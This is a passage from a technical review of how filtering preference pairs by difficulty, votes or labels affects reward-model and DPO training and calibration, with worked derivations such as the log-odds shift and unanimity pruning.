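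| Oracle score gap, Wibisono and colleagues | Small gaps | 20% often enough | Label, if it can differ from the oracle's ranking |
| Combined signed gaps, Deng and colleagues | Pairs with weak combined support for the label | 10% | Label |
| Signed implicit gap, Qi and colleagues | Large gaps | 10% | Label |
| Loss on held-out pairs, Gao and colleagues | High losses | 50% or 60% | Label |
| DeepSeek-R1's verdict, Anugraha and colleagues | Verdicts that differ from the label | About 70% | Label |
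| Qwen3-4B's five verdicts, Anugraha and colleagues | Examples it gets right every time | About 29% of the remainder | Label |
| Agreement with other models, Liu and colleagues | Labels that conflict with the models | 65% | Label |

### Pilots trained on the same pairs

A rule that uses only the answers can still depend on the label if the pilot model trained on the pairs it scores. Suppose the pilot would favour answer A by a margin of 2 after training on the rest of the data. Adding this pair with a label for A might raise the margin to 2.5, while a label for B might lower it to 1.5. A filter that deletes pairs with margins above 2 would then remove the pair if the annotator agreed with the pilot and chose A, but keep it if the annotator chose B.

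The split-half procedure of Gao and colleagues avoids this problem as long as comparisons that share a prompt stay in the same half, because models trained on one half score the other. Deng and colleagues train their small DPO model on a random sample of the dataset and then score the whole dataset, including that sample. Their rule already uses the label, but the sampled pairs still have an advantage because training has pushed their gaps towards their labels.

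### The dispute over easy and hard pairs

Wibisono and colleagues set out to explain why earlier studies disagreed about which pairs to keep. With the oracle, easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones. This held for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

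Gao and colleagues also found that removing hard pairs improved DPO, in tests on four chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Keeping only the easiest half of the UltraFeedback dataset raised a Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%, and a Llama 3 model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

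Qi and colleagues found the opposite. They trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on four datasets and compared several ways of choosing 10% of the pairs, including Gao and colleagues' method. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training dataset | Smallest implicit gaps | Method of Gao and colleagues | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56 | 69.23 | 68.82 | 70.08 |
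| Skywork | 75.88 | 73.06 | 71.89 | 78.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27 | 71.93 | 70.18 | 73.91 |
| RLHFlow | 75.24 | 75.15 | 73.92 | 75.62 |

Training on pairs with small gaps beat training on a random tenth of the data on every dataset, but beat training on the full data on only one. The overall scores also combine large gains and losses. On Skywork, accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 68.9% to 77.9%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Qi and colleagues say their method beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases, but it does so in 11 of their 20 RewardBench scores, counting both the overall scores and those for each type of question.

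In the DPO experiments, models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps beat those trained on the full data on seven of eight win rates. However, training on a random tenth of Skywork also beat training on the full dataset, with a length-adjusted win rate of 19.6% against 18.1%, so matching the full data is weak evidence that a rule chooses pairs well. A comparison with a random subset of the same size is more informative.

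Part of the conflict arises because the studies measure difficulty differently. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and gaps from an external reward model. Pairs with large positive implicit gaps had widely varying external gaps, some of them strongly negative. A pair that Wibisono and colleagues count as easy could therefore be hard by Qi and colleagues' measure. This cannot explain the disagreement between Qi and Gao, because their measures rank pairs the same way when computed from the same model. However, they used different models to select pairs, and Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own.

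The share of data kept may matter more. Qi and colleagues tested Gao's method keeping 10% of the data, far below the 50% or 60% that Gao and colleagues used. Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance because only the simplest remain. Qi and colleagues also describe Gao's method as using "policy margin and reward-model uncertainty" rather than loss on held-out pairs, so they may not have reproduced it exactly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against removing only the hardest 40% or 50%.

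Label noise is another possible explanation, since mislabelled pairs are hard for a good model to predict. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset, but this did not prevent the loss of performance. Flipping a whole group corrects more labels than it spoils only if more than half of them are wrong. If people split evenly on a pair, both labels are equally good, so flipping achieves nothing. The experiment makes it unlikely that most hard pairs were mislabelled, but many could still have been.

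A more selective kind of flipping did help in Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed the labels and added them to the training data. Their best model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. These pairs had failed checks against other models' judgements, so wrong labels were probably more common among them than among Gao's hard pairs. Some of the labels they reversed could still have been honest minority votes. Accuracy on a benchmark with one correct answer per question would not reveal this.

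Label noise doesn't explain the whole conflict. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs had an advantage even with an oracle, and Qi and colleagues got good results with pairs from the end of the ranking where wrong labels should be most common.

Model size doesn't explain these results either. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, because larger models could learn from harder pairs. Wibisono and colleagues also found that small models gained most from easy pairs. If that pattern held, the 2-billion-parameter reward models of Qi and colleagues should have done worse with hard pairs than with random ones, but they did better. Something other than size may make a pair useful to a particular model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*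 estimates the influence of individual pairs on validation data and reports that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

Results from reasoning tasks are less relevant to this dispute than they seem, because they concern how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard it is to choose between two answers. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) finds that GRPO works best on problems the starting model solves only occasionally, with gains of more than 30 percentage points over easy problems in some settings. GRPO learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. In preference data, a hard problem can still produce an easy comparison if one answer is right and the other is nonsense.

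The case for easy pairs is stronger for DPO than for reward models, since Gao and colleagues tested only DPO and caution that their results may not carry over to RLHF. Wibisono and colleagues still disagree with Qi and colleagues about reward models. A direct test would use a single selection model to rank the pairs in one dataset by difficulty, then train the same reward model separately on the easiest, middle and hardest tenths.

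### Calibration in these studies

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues measure calibration. Qi and colleagues report reward model accuracy and chatbot win rates. Gao and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores, and find that their filter increases the implicit reward model's accuracy and margins on test pairs. They take the larger margins as a sign of a more robust reward model, but larger margins improve calibration only if the model was underconfident before.

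The other studies also judge their filters mainly by benchmark performance. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so its margins give probabilities, but Liu and colleagues evaluate how well it ranks answers. R3 picks one of two answers rather than giving a margin, and Anugraha and colleagues test whether its picks are right.

Deng and colleagues' theory comes closest to addressing calibration. It assumes that each label depends on the true score gap plus a random error. These errors shrink the learned scores towards zero, as swapped labels do. Selecting pairs with large observed gaps inflates the scores, because it favours pairs where the error happened to increase the gap. Deng and colleagues recommend using this inflation to offset the shrinkage, but their rule chooses the pairs with the strongest combined support for the label and does not ensure that the two effects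 cancel. They also note that the loss does not limit the scores if the model can rank every selected pair correctly, so the developer needs regularisation or early stopping.

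## Filters that depend on the votes or the label

A filter that uses the label changes how often each answer wins in the training data. A reward model learns its probabilities from those frequencies, so its confidence changes too. Bayes' theorem gives the size and direction of the change.

### The log-odds shift

Suppose annotators label a certain kind of pair "A" with probability p and "B" otherwise. A filter keeps such a pair with probability a if its label is A and with probability b if its label is B. Among the surviving pairs, the share labelled A is

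$$P(A \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The odds of A against B are therefore the original odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/b. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid \text{kept})}{P(B \mid \text{kept})} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{a}{b}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward margin between A and B is the log-odds that A is preferred. A filter that keeps a fraction a of the pairs labelled A and a fraction b of those labelled B therefore shifts the best-fitting margin by log(a/b). If 75% of the labels favour A, the odds are 3 and the best-fitting margin is 1.10. Deleting half of the pairs labelled A lowers the odds to 1.5, A's share to 60% and the margin to 0.41. Deleting half of the pairs labelled B instead raises the odds to 6, A's share to 86% and the margin to 1.79. Deleting 99% of the pairs regardless of label leaves all three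 unchanged.

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, derive this shift for logistic regression and note that it still holds when a and b vary between examples. Wang and Kim (2020), in *Maximum sampled conditional likelihood for informative subsampling*, give a version that also covers numerical outcomes. They point out that ordinary training on the remaining data gives biased estimates when selection depends on the outcome. Ordinary training is still sound, and makes the best use of the remaining data, when selection depends only on the inputs.

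Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is too few to estimate the odds for that pair. In these datasets, a filter shifts the odds across groups of pairs that the reward model treats alike, such as questions about gifts where one answer is long and careful and the other is short. If the filter deletes most of the pairs where the long answer won and few of those where it lost, the model learns a weaker preference for long answers to such questions.

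### Three annotators and the unanimity filter

Suppose three annotators judge a pair independently, and each prefers A with probability 0.9. Their votes can fall in four ways:

| Votes | Probability | Majority label | Unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for A | 72.9% | A | Deletes the pair |
| Two for A, one for B | 24.3% | A | Keeps the pair |
| One for A, two for B | 2.7% | B | Keeps the pair |
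| Three for B | 0.1% | B | Deletes the pair |

Before filtering, the majority label is A for 97.2% of these pairs, and 90% of individual votes are for A. The filter keeps 27% of the pairs. Among those kept, the majority label is A for 90% (24.3 out of 27). The share of individual votes for A falls much further, to 63.3%, because every remaining pair has exactly one dissenter.

The log-odds shift gives the same answer. A vote for A survives unless both other annotators also choose A, so a = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A vote for B survives unless both others choose B, so b = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The shift is log(0.19/0.99) = −1.65, which reduces the margin from 2.20 to 0.55.

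For any p, a surviving pair has a majority for A with probability p. In that case two of its three votes are for A, and otherwise one is. The expected share of votes for A is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}p + \frac{1}{3}(1-p) = \frac{1+p}{3}$$

This share cannot exceed two thirds, however strongly people prefer A. Pairs with 60% agreement drop to 53.3%, and pairs with 99% agreement drop to 66.3%. The order stays the same, so a model trained on enough of these votes could still rank answers correctly, but it would lose almost all of its confidence.

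With majority labels, the 90% share on split pairs happens to equal p, the probability that one person prefers A. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show in a simplified model that training on majority labels teaches a classifier the majority's probability, which is more extreme than an individual's. With many annotators, the scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of annotators. In the three-annotator example, majority voting inflates the margin from 2.20 to 3.55, and the unanimity filter brings it back to exactly 2.20. The cancellation is special to three annotators, as a comparison with five shows:

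| Share favouring A when p = 0.9 | Three annotators | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, all pairs | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Majority labels, split pairs | 90.0% | 97.9% |
| Individual votes, all pairs | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Individual votes, split pairs | 63.3% | 75.6% |

With five annotators, deleting unanimous pairs barely changes the majority labels, and a model trained on those labels remains overconfident about individual votes. The largest share of votes that can agree on a remaining pair also rises, to four in five, because one dissenter is enough to split a pair.

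Even with three annotators, the cancellation works only if the network can distinguish clear pairs from contested ones. Suppose a group of pairs look similar, but everyone prefers A on half of them and 80% of people prefer A on the rest, for an average of 90%. The filter keeps only contested pairs, and the majority label on those is A 80% of the time. A network that can't distinguish the two kinds learns 80% for the whole group instead of 90%.

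### What remains after unanimity pruning

With three annotators, a filter that keeps only split votes retains a pair with probability 3p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who prefer one of the answers. This is 75% when people split evenly, 72% when 60% prefer one answer, 27% at 90% and only 3% at 99%. If half the pairs in a dataset have 60% agreement and half have 99%, the near-even pairs make up 96% of what remains. The network then has few examples of clear preferences. If people never disagree about a certain kind of pair, the filter removes every example of it, and the network's margin on such pairs depends entirely on what it learned from other kinds.

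The filter can also produce data that no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, so each margin is 2.20. Under the Bradley-Terry model the margins add, so the margin between A and C is 4.39 and 98.8% of people prefer A. On split pairs judged by three annotators, the shares fall to 63.3% for the first two pairs and 66.3% for A over C, with margins of 0.55 and 0.67. But if the first two margins are 0.55, the model requires the margin between A and C to be 1.09, not 0.67.

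Training therefore produces a compromise that depends on how many pairs of each kind survive. If the unpruned dataset compares A with B, B with C and A with C equally often, the best-fitting model gives A a 62% chance against B and a 73% chance against C. The 73% is above the two-thirds ceiling on the votes, but far below the 98.8% of people who prefer A to C.

### Filters that use a pilot's loss

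Some filters delete pairs with a low loss, meaning those whose label a pilot model already predicts confidently. Suppose nine people in ten prefer response A to response B, and the pilot model correctly gives A a 90% chance. The loss is 0.11 if the label is A and 2.30 if it is B. A filter that deletes every pair with a loss below 0.2 therefore keeps only the pairs labelled B, even though most people prefer A.

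A less strict filter can also reverse the preference. If it keeps 5% of the pairs labelled A and all of those labelled B, the odds fall from 9 to 0.45, and 31% of the remaining labels favour A. In general, the preference reverses when a/b is less than (1 − p)/p, which is one ninth here. The unanimity filter cannot reverse a preference in this way, because it keeps or deletes all the votes on a pair together. In the three-annotator example its ratio is 0.19, which is above one ninth.

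Qi and colleagues' selection rule carries this risk because it favours labels to which the selecting model gives a low probability. Yet their reward models ranked most RewardBench pairs correctly, so the rule did not reverse preferences overall. The selecting model's implicit rewards may have predicted preferences poorly, in which case many of the favoured labels would have been right. Partial reversal could explain the fall in reasoning accuracy on the Skywork dataset, but so could a shortage of suitable reasoning examples.

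Filters that delete high-loss pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose 75% of people prefer A and the pilot model predicts this correctly. The loss is 0.29 if the label is A and 1.39 if it is B, so a cut-off between the two deletes every B label. The remaining labels all favour A, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. A model trained on them could overestimate the chance that a person prefers A by almost 25 percentage points. The greater confidence is justified if the deleted labels were mistakes, but not if they were honest minority votes, because the filter has then removed the evidence that people disagree.

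The data pipeline for R3 used both kinds of filter. The first kept only examples whose label matched DeepSeek-R1's verdict, and the second removed examples that a small model always got right. Used alone, the second filter could have left mostly surprising labels. But where DeepSeek-R1 reliably preferred A, the first filter left almost no B labels, so the second could reduce the number of A labels but had few B labels to keep.

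### Local case-control sampling

A developer can correct for a filter that favours surprising labels if they know each example's probability of surviving it. Fithian and Hastie designed local case-control sampling to do this when fitting logistic regression to very large datasets in which most labels are easy to predict, as in spam filtering. They based it on case-control studies in epidemiology, which deliberately include a higher proportion of sick people than the population. Their method uses a pilot model's predictions to adjust the balance of labels separately for each kind of example.

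Let y be 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B, and let $\tilde p(x)$ be the pilot's probability that pair x has the label A. The method keeps the pair with probability

$$|y - \tilde p(x)|$$

If the pilot gives A a 90% chance, the filter keeps a pair labelled A with probability 10% and a pair labelled B with probability 90%. If that 90% estimate is correct, 900 of 1,000 such pairs are labelled A and 100 are labelled B, so the filter keeps 90 of each on average.

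Here a is $1 - \tilde p$ and b is $\tilde p$, so the log-odds shift is minus the pilot's margin. If the pilot's probabilities are right, the surviving labels split evenly on each pair, and a model trained on them without correction would predict 50% everywhere. Fithian and Hastie correct this by adding the pilot's coefficients to the new model's, which adds the pilot's log-odds to each prediction.

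The correction also works when the pilot is wrong. Suppose the pilot gives A an 80% chance when the true chance is 90%. Of the 1,000 pairs, the filter keeps 180 labelled A and 80 labelled B. A new model trained on these pairs learns a margin of log(180/80) = 0.81, which is the pilot's error in log-odds. Adding the pilot's margin of 1.39 gives 2.20, the correct margin for 90%.

Surprising labels are worth keeping because we can learn more about the log-odds from an even split than from a lopsided one. The information in one label is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 when 90% of labels favour A. The full 1,000 pairs therefore contain 90 units. The 180 pairs that survive the filter contain 45 units, while 180 pairs chosen at random would contain about 16.

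The retained pairs contain exactly half the information of the full dataset at any p, because the method keeps a share 2p(1 − p) of the pairs and each has an information value of 0.25. This doubles the variance of the estimates and makes standard errors about 41% larger. Fithian and Hastie prove this result for large samples when the logistic model is correct and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data. Multiplying the acceptance probabilities by a constant c > 1, and giving extra weight to any pair whose probability would exceed 1, reduces the variance factor from 2 to 1 + 1/c. When most labels are very predictable, c = 5 keeps about three times as many examples as c = 1, and the variance is only 20% larger than with the full dataset.

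Selection is harder to correct for when the model is too simple for the data. Fithian and Hastie invent an example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a disease in people with a family history of it and lowers the risk in everyone else. In the full population, a logistic regression with a single oatmeal effect estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When the sample has equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the estimate is 0.44. The estimate reverses because sampling changes how much each group influences it, and the usual correction can't repair this because it changes only the intercept.

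Local case-control sampling avoids that bias in large samples if the pilot approaches the best fit the model could achieve on the full data. For a reward model, the correction would add the pilot's margin to the new model's margin. The pilot's margin is also a difference between two scores, so the corrected model would still have one score per answer. However, the proofs cover linear logistic regression, and the same guarantees may not hold for a neural network trained for a limited time.

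### Testing on a pruned set

The log-odds shift also applies to test data. Suppose a reward model predicts individual votes perfectly, and the developer tests it only on pairs on which three annotators disagreed. The table shows the effect at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Share of pairs that survive | Favoured answer's share of surviving votes | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
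| 60% | 72% | 53.3% | 6.7 points |
| 75% | 56% | 58.3% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 27% | 63.3% | 26.7 points |

If the unpruned set has equal numbers of pairs at each level, the model's ECE on the pruned set is 0.138, although its true calibration error is zero. A developer who shrank the margins in response would make a calibrated model underconfident.

Pruning both the training and test sets hides the opposite error, underconfidence. A model trained on individual votes from split pairs learns to predict a 63.3% preference for a response that 90% of people prefer. It looks perfectly calibrated on a test set of split pairs, but it is underconfident by 26.7 points on an unpruned set.

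In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) used a medical prediction simulation to compare selection by difficulty with selection by label. They generated 10,000 cases and a model that predicted their outcomes with perfect calibration. When they mainly kept cases near the model's decision boundary, the share of positive cases it identified fell from 75% to 63%, but its calibration plot stayed accurate. When they kept all the negative cases and half the positive ones, the model still identified 75% of positives but looked miscalibrated. The log-odds shift explains this apparent miscalibration, since only a third of the kept cases with a predicted chance of 50% were positive. Weighting each kept case by the inverse of its probability of being kept recovered the true calibration.

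The weights can't restore unanimous pairs to a pruned test set, because the filter removes all of them. The developer needs the original pairs or a fresh random sample.

A filter can distort calibration without using the label if it uses information about the label that the model's score leaves out. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search and other components then remove some ads before an auction. ECE was 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when the model produced its scores and 7.8 to 8.1 points just before the auction, although the model had not changed. For the highest-scoring ads, the predicted probability of relevance was 6 to 24 points too high.

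To find the cause, Somani and colleagues separated the model's original error from the effects of selection. For ads with similar scores, their formula is

$$\text{error among survivors} = \text{original error} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, \text{survival})}{P(\text{survival})}$$

where error means the average of R, and R is the outcome minus the predicted probability. Applied to individual votes in the three-annotator example, the covariance is −0.072 and the survival probability is 0.27. Dividing gives −0.267, the same 26.7 points as in the table. In the advertising system, this selection effect within groups of similar scores accounted for almost all of the overstatement.

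Selecting by the score alone does not cause this problem, because it adds no information about the outcome beyond the score. In simulations on Criteo advertising data, the distortion was roughly ten times larger when the filter used information withheld from the model than when the filter and the model used the same information. These simulations predicted ad relevance rather than preferences, but the formula applies to any predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

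### Evidence from flipped labels

The closest experiments on reward models swap labels at random instead of deleting unanimous pairs. Flipping a share f of the labels changes the frequency of A from p to

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f$$

If f is one third, this equals (1 + p)/3. Flipping a random third of labels therefore has the same effect on the frequency of A as keeping only the individual votes from pairs that split three annotators. At p = 0.9, both reduce the frequency to 63.3%, while flipping 30% of labels reduces it to 66%.

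This makes the noise experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* useful indirect evidence. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels moved probabilities towards 50% and cut ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. But a model that had correctly predicted 90% would predict 66% if it learned the frequency in the flipped labels, making it underconfident by 24 points. ECE has no sign, so the remaining 0.086 could be overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

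The researchers found the same movement towards 50% across four datasets and several model sizes. With 30% of labels flipped, models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy on each dataset's evaluation set. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing is already right half the time. For example, a model with an original accuracy of 65% would fall to 51% if it kept 79% of that accuracy.

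Probabilities collapsed fastest for models trained on two of the datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The researchers suggest that the labels in these two datasets may have been noisier from the start. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that 50 people who judged pairs from the same Anthropic dataset agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time.

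Wu repeated the flipping experiment on that dataset with an 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, training each with several random seeds. Flipping about 16% of labels for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma halved the average margin in favour of the chosen answer. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped. With half the labels flipped, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test set to almost none, and confident wrong predictions did not increase.

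If a model fits the label frequencies exactly, its margins on nearly even pairs should halve when 25% of the labels are flipped, and its margins on clear pairs should halve at a lower flip rate. DeBERTa's result fits this prediction, but Gemma's margins shrank more slowly. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data, so Gemma's margins may not have reached their best-fitting size even with clean labels. Wu reports margins and accuracy but not ECE, so the experiment confirms that the models became less confident but doesn't show whether their calibration improved.

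Random flipping is an incomplete substitute for unanimity pruning, mainly because it leaves every pair in the dataset. If half the pairs were clear before flipping, half are still clear afterward, and the network can learn from all of them that one answer is somewhat better. Pruning may remove almost all the clear pairs. It also makes the dataset smaller, which increases chance errors in the learned scores.

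The unanimity filter also doesn't match a one-third flip rate for other kinds of label. With five annotators and individual votes, it changes label frequencies as much as flipping 18% of labels where p is 90%, and 14% where p is 60%. With majority labels from three annotators, the equivalent rates are 8% and 16%. A single flip rate therefore can't reproduce the filter's effect across a dataset in which p varies.

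Wu's results also show that it matters which labels change. Flipping the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Simple arithmetic suggests the opposite, since reversing a clear preference is a bigger change than reversing a nearly even split. The experiment does not explain why this happened, but it is a reason not to assume that results from random flips carry over to filters that target easy or difficult pairs.

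## Filters that depend only on the two responses

A filter that uses only the prompt and the two responses is equally likely to keep a pair whether it is labelled A or B, so the log-odds shift is zero and only the mix of pairs changes. Removing pairs with large score gaps leaves mostly close calls, and removing pairs with small gaps leaves mostly clear preferences.

Filtering on the two responses alone causes what statisticians call covariate shift, meaning that the training inputs differ from the test inputs but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Reward models learn by maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probability for every pair. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023)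 proves that, for such a model, maximum likelihood on the shifted data still finds the right parameters given enough examples, and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) states a similar result for a reward model that stores one score per response. As the data grow, the fitted scores converge to the true ones for any fixed mix of comparisons that links all the responses, directly or through a chain.

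Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, so each margin is 1. A filter deletes every comparison of A with C because their margin of 2 is too large. The remaining votes still put A one point above B and B one point above C, so a model trained only on these closer pairs correctly gives A an 88% chance of being preferred to C.

Calibration can still fail if the remaining pairs leave the scale of the scores uncertain, if the model later has to score pairs with larger gaps than any in its training data, or if no single set of scores fits both close and clear pairs.

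### How precisely the pairs determine the scale

Suppose a developer knows the relative sizes of all the score gaps and needs only the factor s that converts them into margins. A pair with gap d then has a probability of σ(sd), and the true value of s is 1. One label on that pair carries this much information about s:

$$I = d^2\,p(1-p)$$

This quantity is the Fisher information. The standard error of s is about 1 divided by the square root of the Fisher information summed over all pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the general version for a reward model's final layer, where the difference between the two responses' features replaces d.

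| Gap | Confidence | Information per pair | Standard error from 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.420 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 0.11 |

Pairs with close scores give little information about the scale s because their predicted probabilities barely depend on it. Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 55% to 60% for a pair with a gap of 0.2, but from 88% to 98% for a pair with a gap of 2. Fitting s to 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.2 gives a standard error of about 0.32, so a pair that should get 88% could easily get 80% or 93%. With 1,000 pairs at a gap of 2, the standard error is about 0.05, and the range narrows to between 87% and 89%. A developer would need about 42,000 pairs at a gap of 0.2 to match that precision.

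Very large reward gaps are also uninformative, since nearly all the labels agree. Shen and colleagues compare them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, and recommend comparing responses with moderate differences in reward. For estimating the scale alone, the most informative gap is about 2.4, where confidence is 92%. Many filters would classify such a pair as easy and delete it.

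The result of Ge and colleagues implies that the extra loss on the test pairs depends on how much information a typical test pair carries relative to a typical training pair. If the test pairs have a gap of 2, the expected extra loss is about 42 times as large after training on pairs with a gap of 0.2 as after training on the same number of pairs with a gap of 2.

This error may be small in large datasets. With 100,000 pairs at a gap of 0.2, the standard error of a single scale factor is only 0.03. But a reward model may need a separate scale for each category of prompt, such as medical questions, jokes or code. If the 100,000 pairs are split equally among 100 such categories, the standard error of each category's scale is again 0.32.

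### Sampling error and overfitting

In the scale example, chance can make the estimate too high or too low, but overfitting mostly raises it. A large network trained for long enough on a pair with one vote can predict that the chosen response is almost certain to win, even if only 55% of people would choose it. Its prediction then depends more on the vote the annotator happened to cast than on the true preference.

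*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that this tendency doesn't require a network large enough to memorise its data. The paper studies logistic regression where the model is correct and there are many more examples than parameters. When both numbers are large, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Halving the dataset therefore roughly doubles the overconfidence. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularisation. Adding regularisation usually reduces the overconfidence.

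Keeping only pairs with large gaps can bring a model closer to fitting every label, at which point the loss no longer limits the margins between its scores. At a true gap of 4, only about 18 labels in 1,000 favour the worse response, so the model has few exceptions to memorise before it reaches that point.

A filter can also leave too few comparisons for particular responses. Zhu and colleagues imagine three responses, where the first is truly 1 point better than each of the others. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The best-fitting gap between the first and third is then infinite in favour of whichever wins that single comparison, which is the wrong response 27% of the time. A filter could create this imbalance in a dataset that had covered all three responses well.

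Stopping training early limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model's loss on test data can get worse after one pass through the training data, and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic typically trained their preference models for a single pass. But early stopping can also leave margins too small. One pass through a filtered dataset gives the model fewer updates than one pass through the full dataset, so separating the filter's effect from the effect of having less data requires a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

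### Gaps larger than any in training

A model trained only on close pairs must estimate large gaps by adding up small ones. This works if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but small departures from it may not show up in close pairs.

Suppose one vote in ten is a random pick by an annotator who isn't paying attention. In close pairs, this has almost the same effect as shrinking every gap by 10%, so a model trained only on close pairs learns a scale of about 0.9. For a pair with a true gap of 4, it predicts 27 votes per 1,000 for the worse response. The actual number is 66, because half of the random picks go to the worse response. Clear pairs in the training data would have revealed this error.

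Even a correctly specified model becomes less reliable as the test data move away from the training data. Ge and colleagues shift the test inputs of a k-parameter logistic regression by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the labels. The bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to k + r², so the shift adds little to the bound when r is small but accounts for most of it when r is large.

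Reinforcement learning can produce such a move because it trains the chatbot to score higher than the responses in the preference data. Bai and colleagues said their models' probabilities were trustworthy only within the tested range of scores, and found serious failures when training pushed scores much higher. Deleting clear pairs narrows the tested range if the developer also removes them from the test set.

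### Different slopes for close and clear pairs

A model can also be too simple to fit all the pairs at once. Suppose a network scores responses using a single feature with one weight, or slope. In close pairs, the responses differ by 0.5 units and 62% of people prefer the one with more of the feature, which matches a slope of 1. In clear pairs, they differ by 3 units and 86% prefer the one with more, which matches a slope of 0.6. The table shows what the network learns if the full dataset has equal numbers of close and clear pairs.

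| Pairs kept | Slope learned | Prediction for close pairs (true value 62%) | Prediction for clear pairs (true value 86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 58% | 87% |
| Close pairs only | 1.00 | 62% | 95% |
| Clear pairs only | 0.60 | 57% | 86% |

Training only on close pairs makes the model overconfident on clear ones by more than 9 points, while training only on clear pairs makes it underconfident on close ones by about 5 points. In both cases the model is perfectly calibrated on the kind of pair it trained on, so a test set filtered the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

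Differences in annotators' attention could produce slopes that vary in this way. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator's log-odds as a default preference plus the reward gap multiplied by attention. The same reward gap then produces a weaker preference in the votes on pairs that get less attention. The labels depend only on the combined log-odds, so an attentive annotator with a small reward gap looks the same as a distracted one with a large gap. A model can still predict votes, but equal reward gaps may need different margins.

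Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be nearly correctly specified. This is plausible for scores, since a large network can represent almost any function of a prompt and a response. It could even learn a separate scale for each prompt if each prompt has only two responses. But if there are three or more, A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C, and a larger network can't remove that constraint.

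Giving more weight to the kinds of pair the filter made rarer can help. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarises earlier work on models with a fixed set of parameters, which found that such weighting is needed only when the model is incorrect. If a filter keeps one clear pair in ten, giving each remaining clear pair a weight of 10 restores the original balance, and in the example the slope returns to about 0.62. Weighting can't restore the balance if the filter deletes every clear pair. It also makes estimates less precise, so it does more harm than good when the model is correct.

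### The experiment by Lin and colleagues

The most relevant experiment on real reward models is in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks pairs by preference difference, the absolute gap between a pilot model's scores for the two responses, and deletes the pairs with the smallest gaps.

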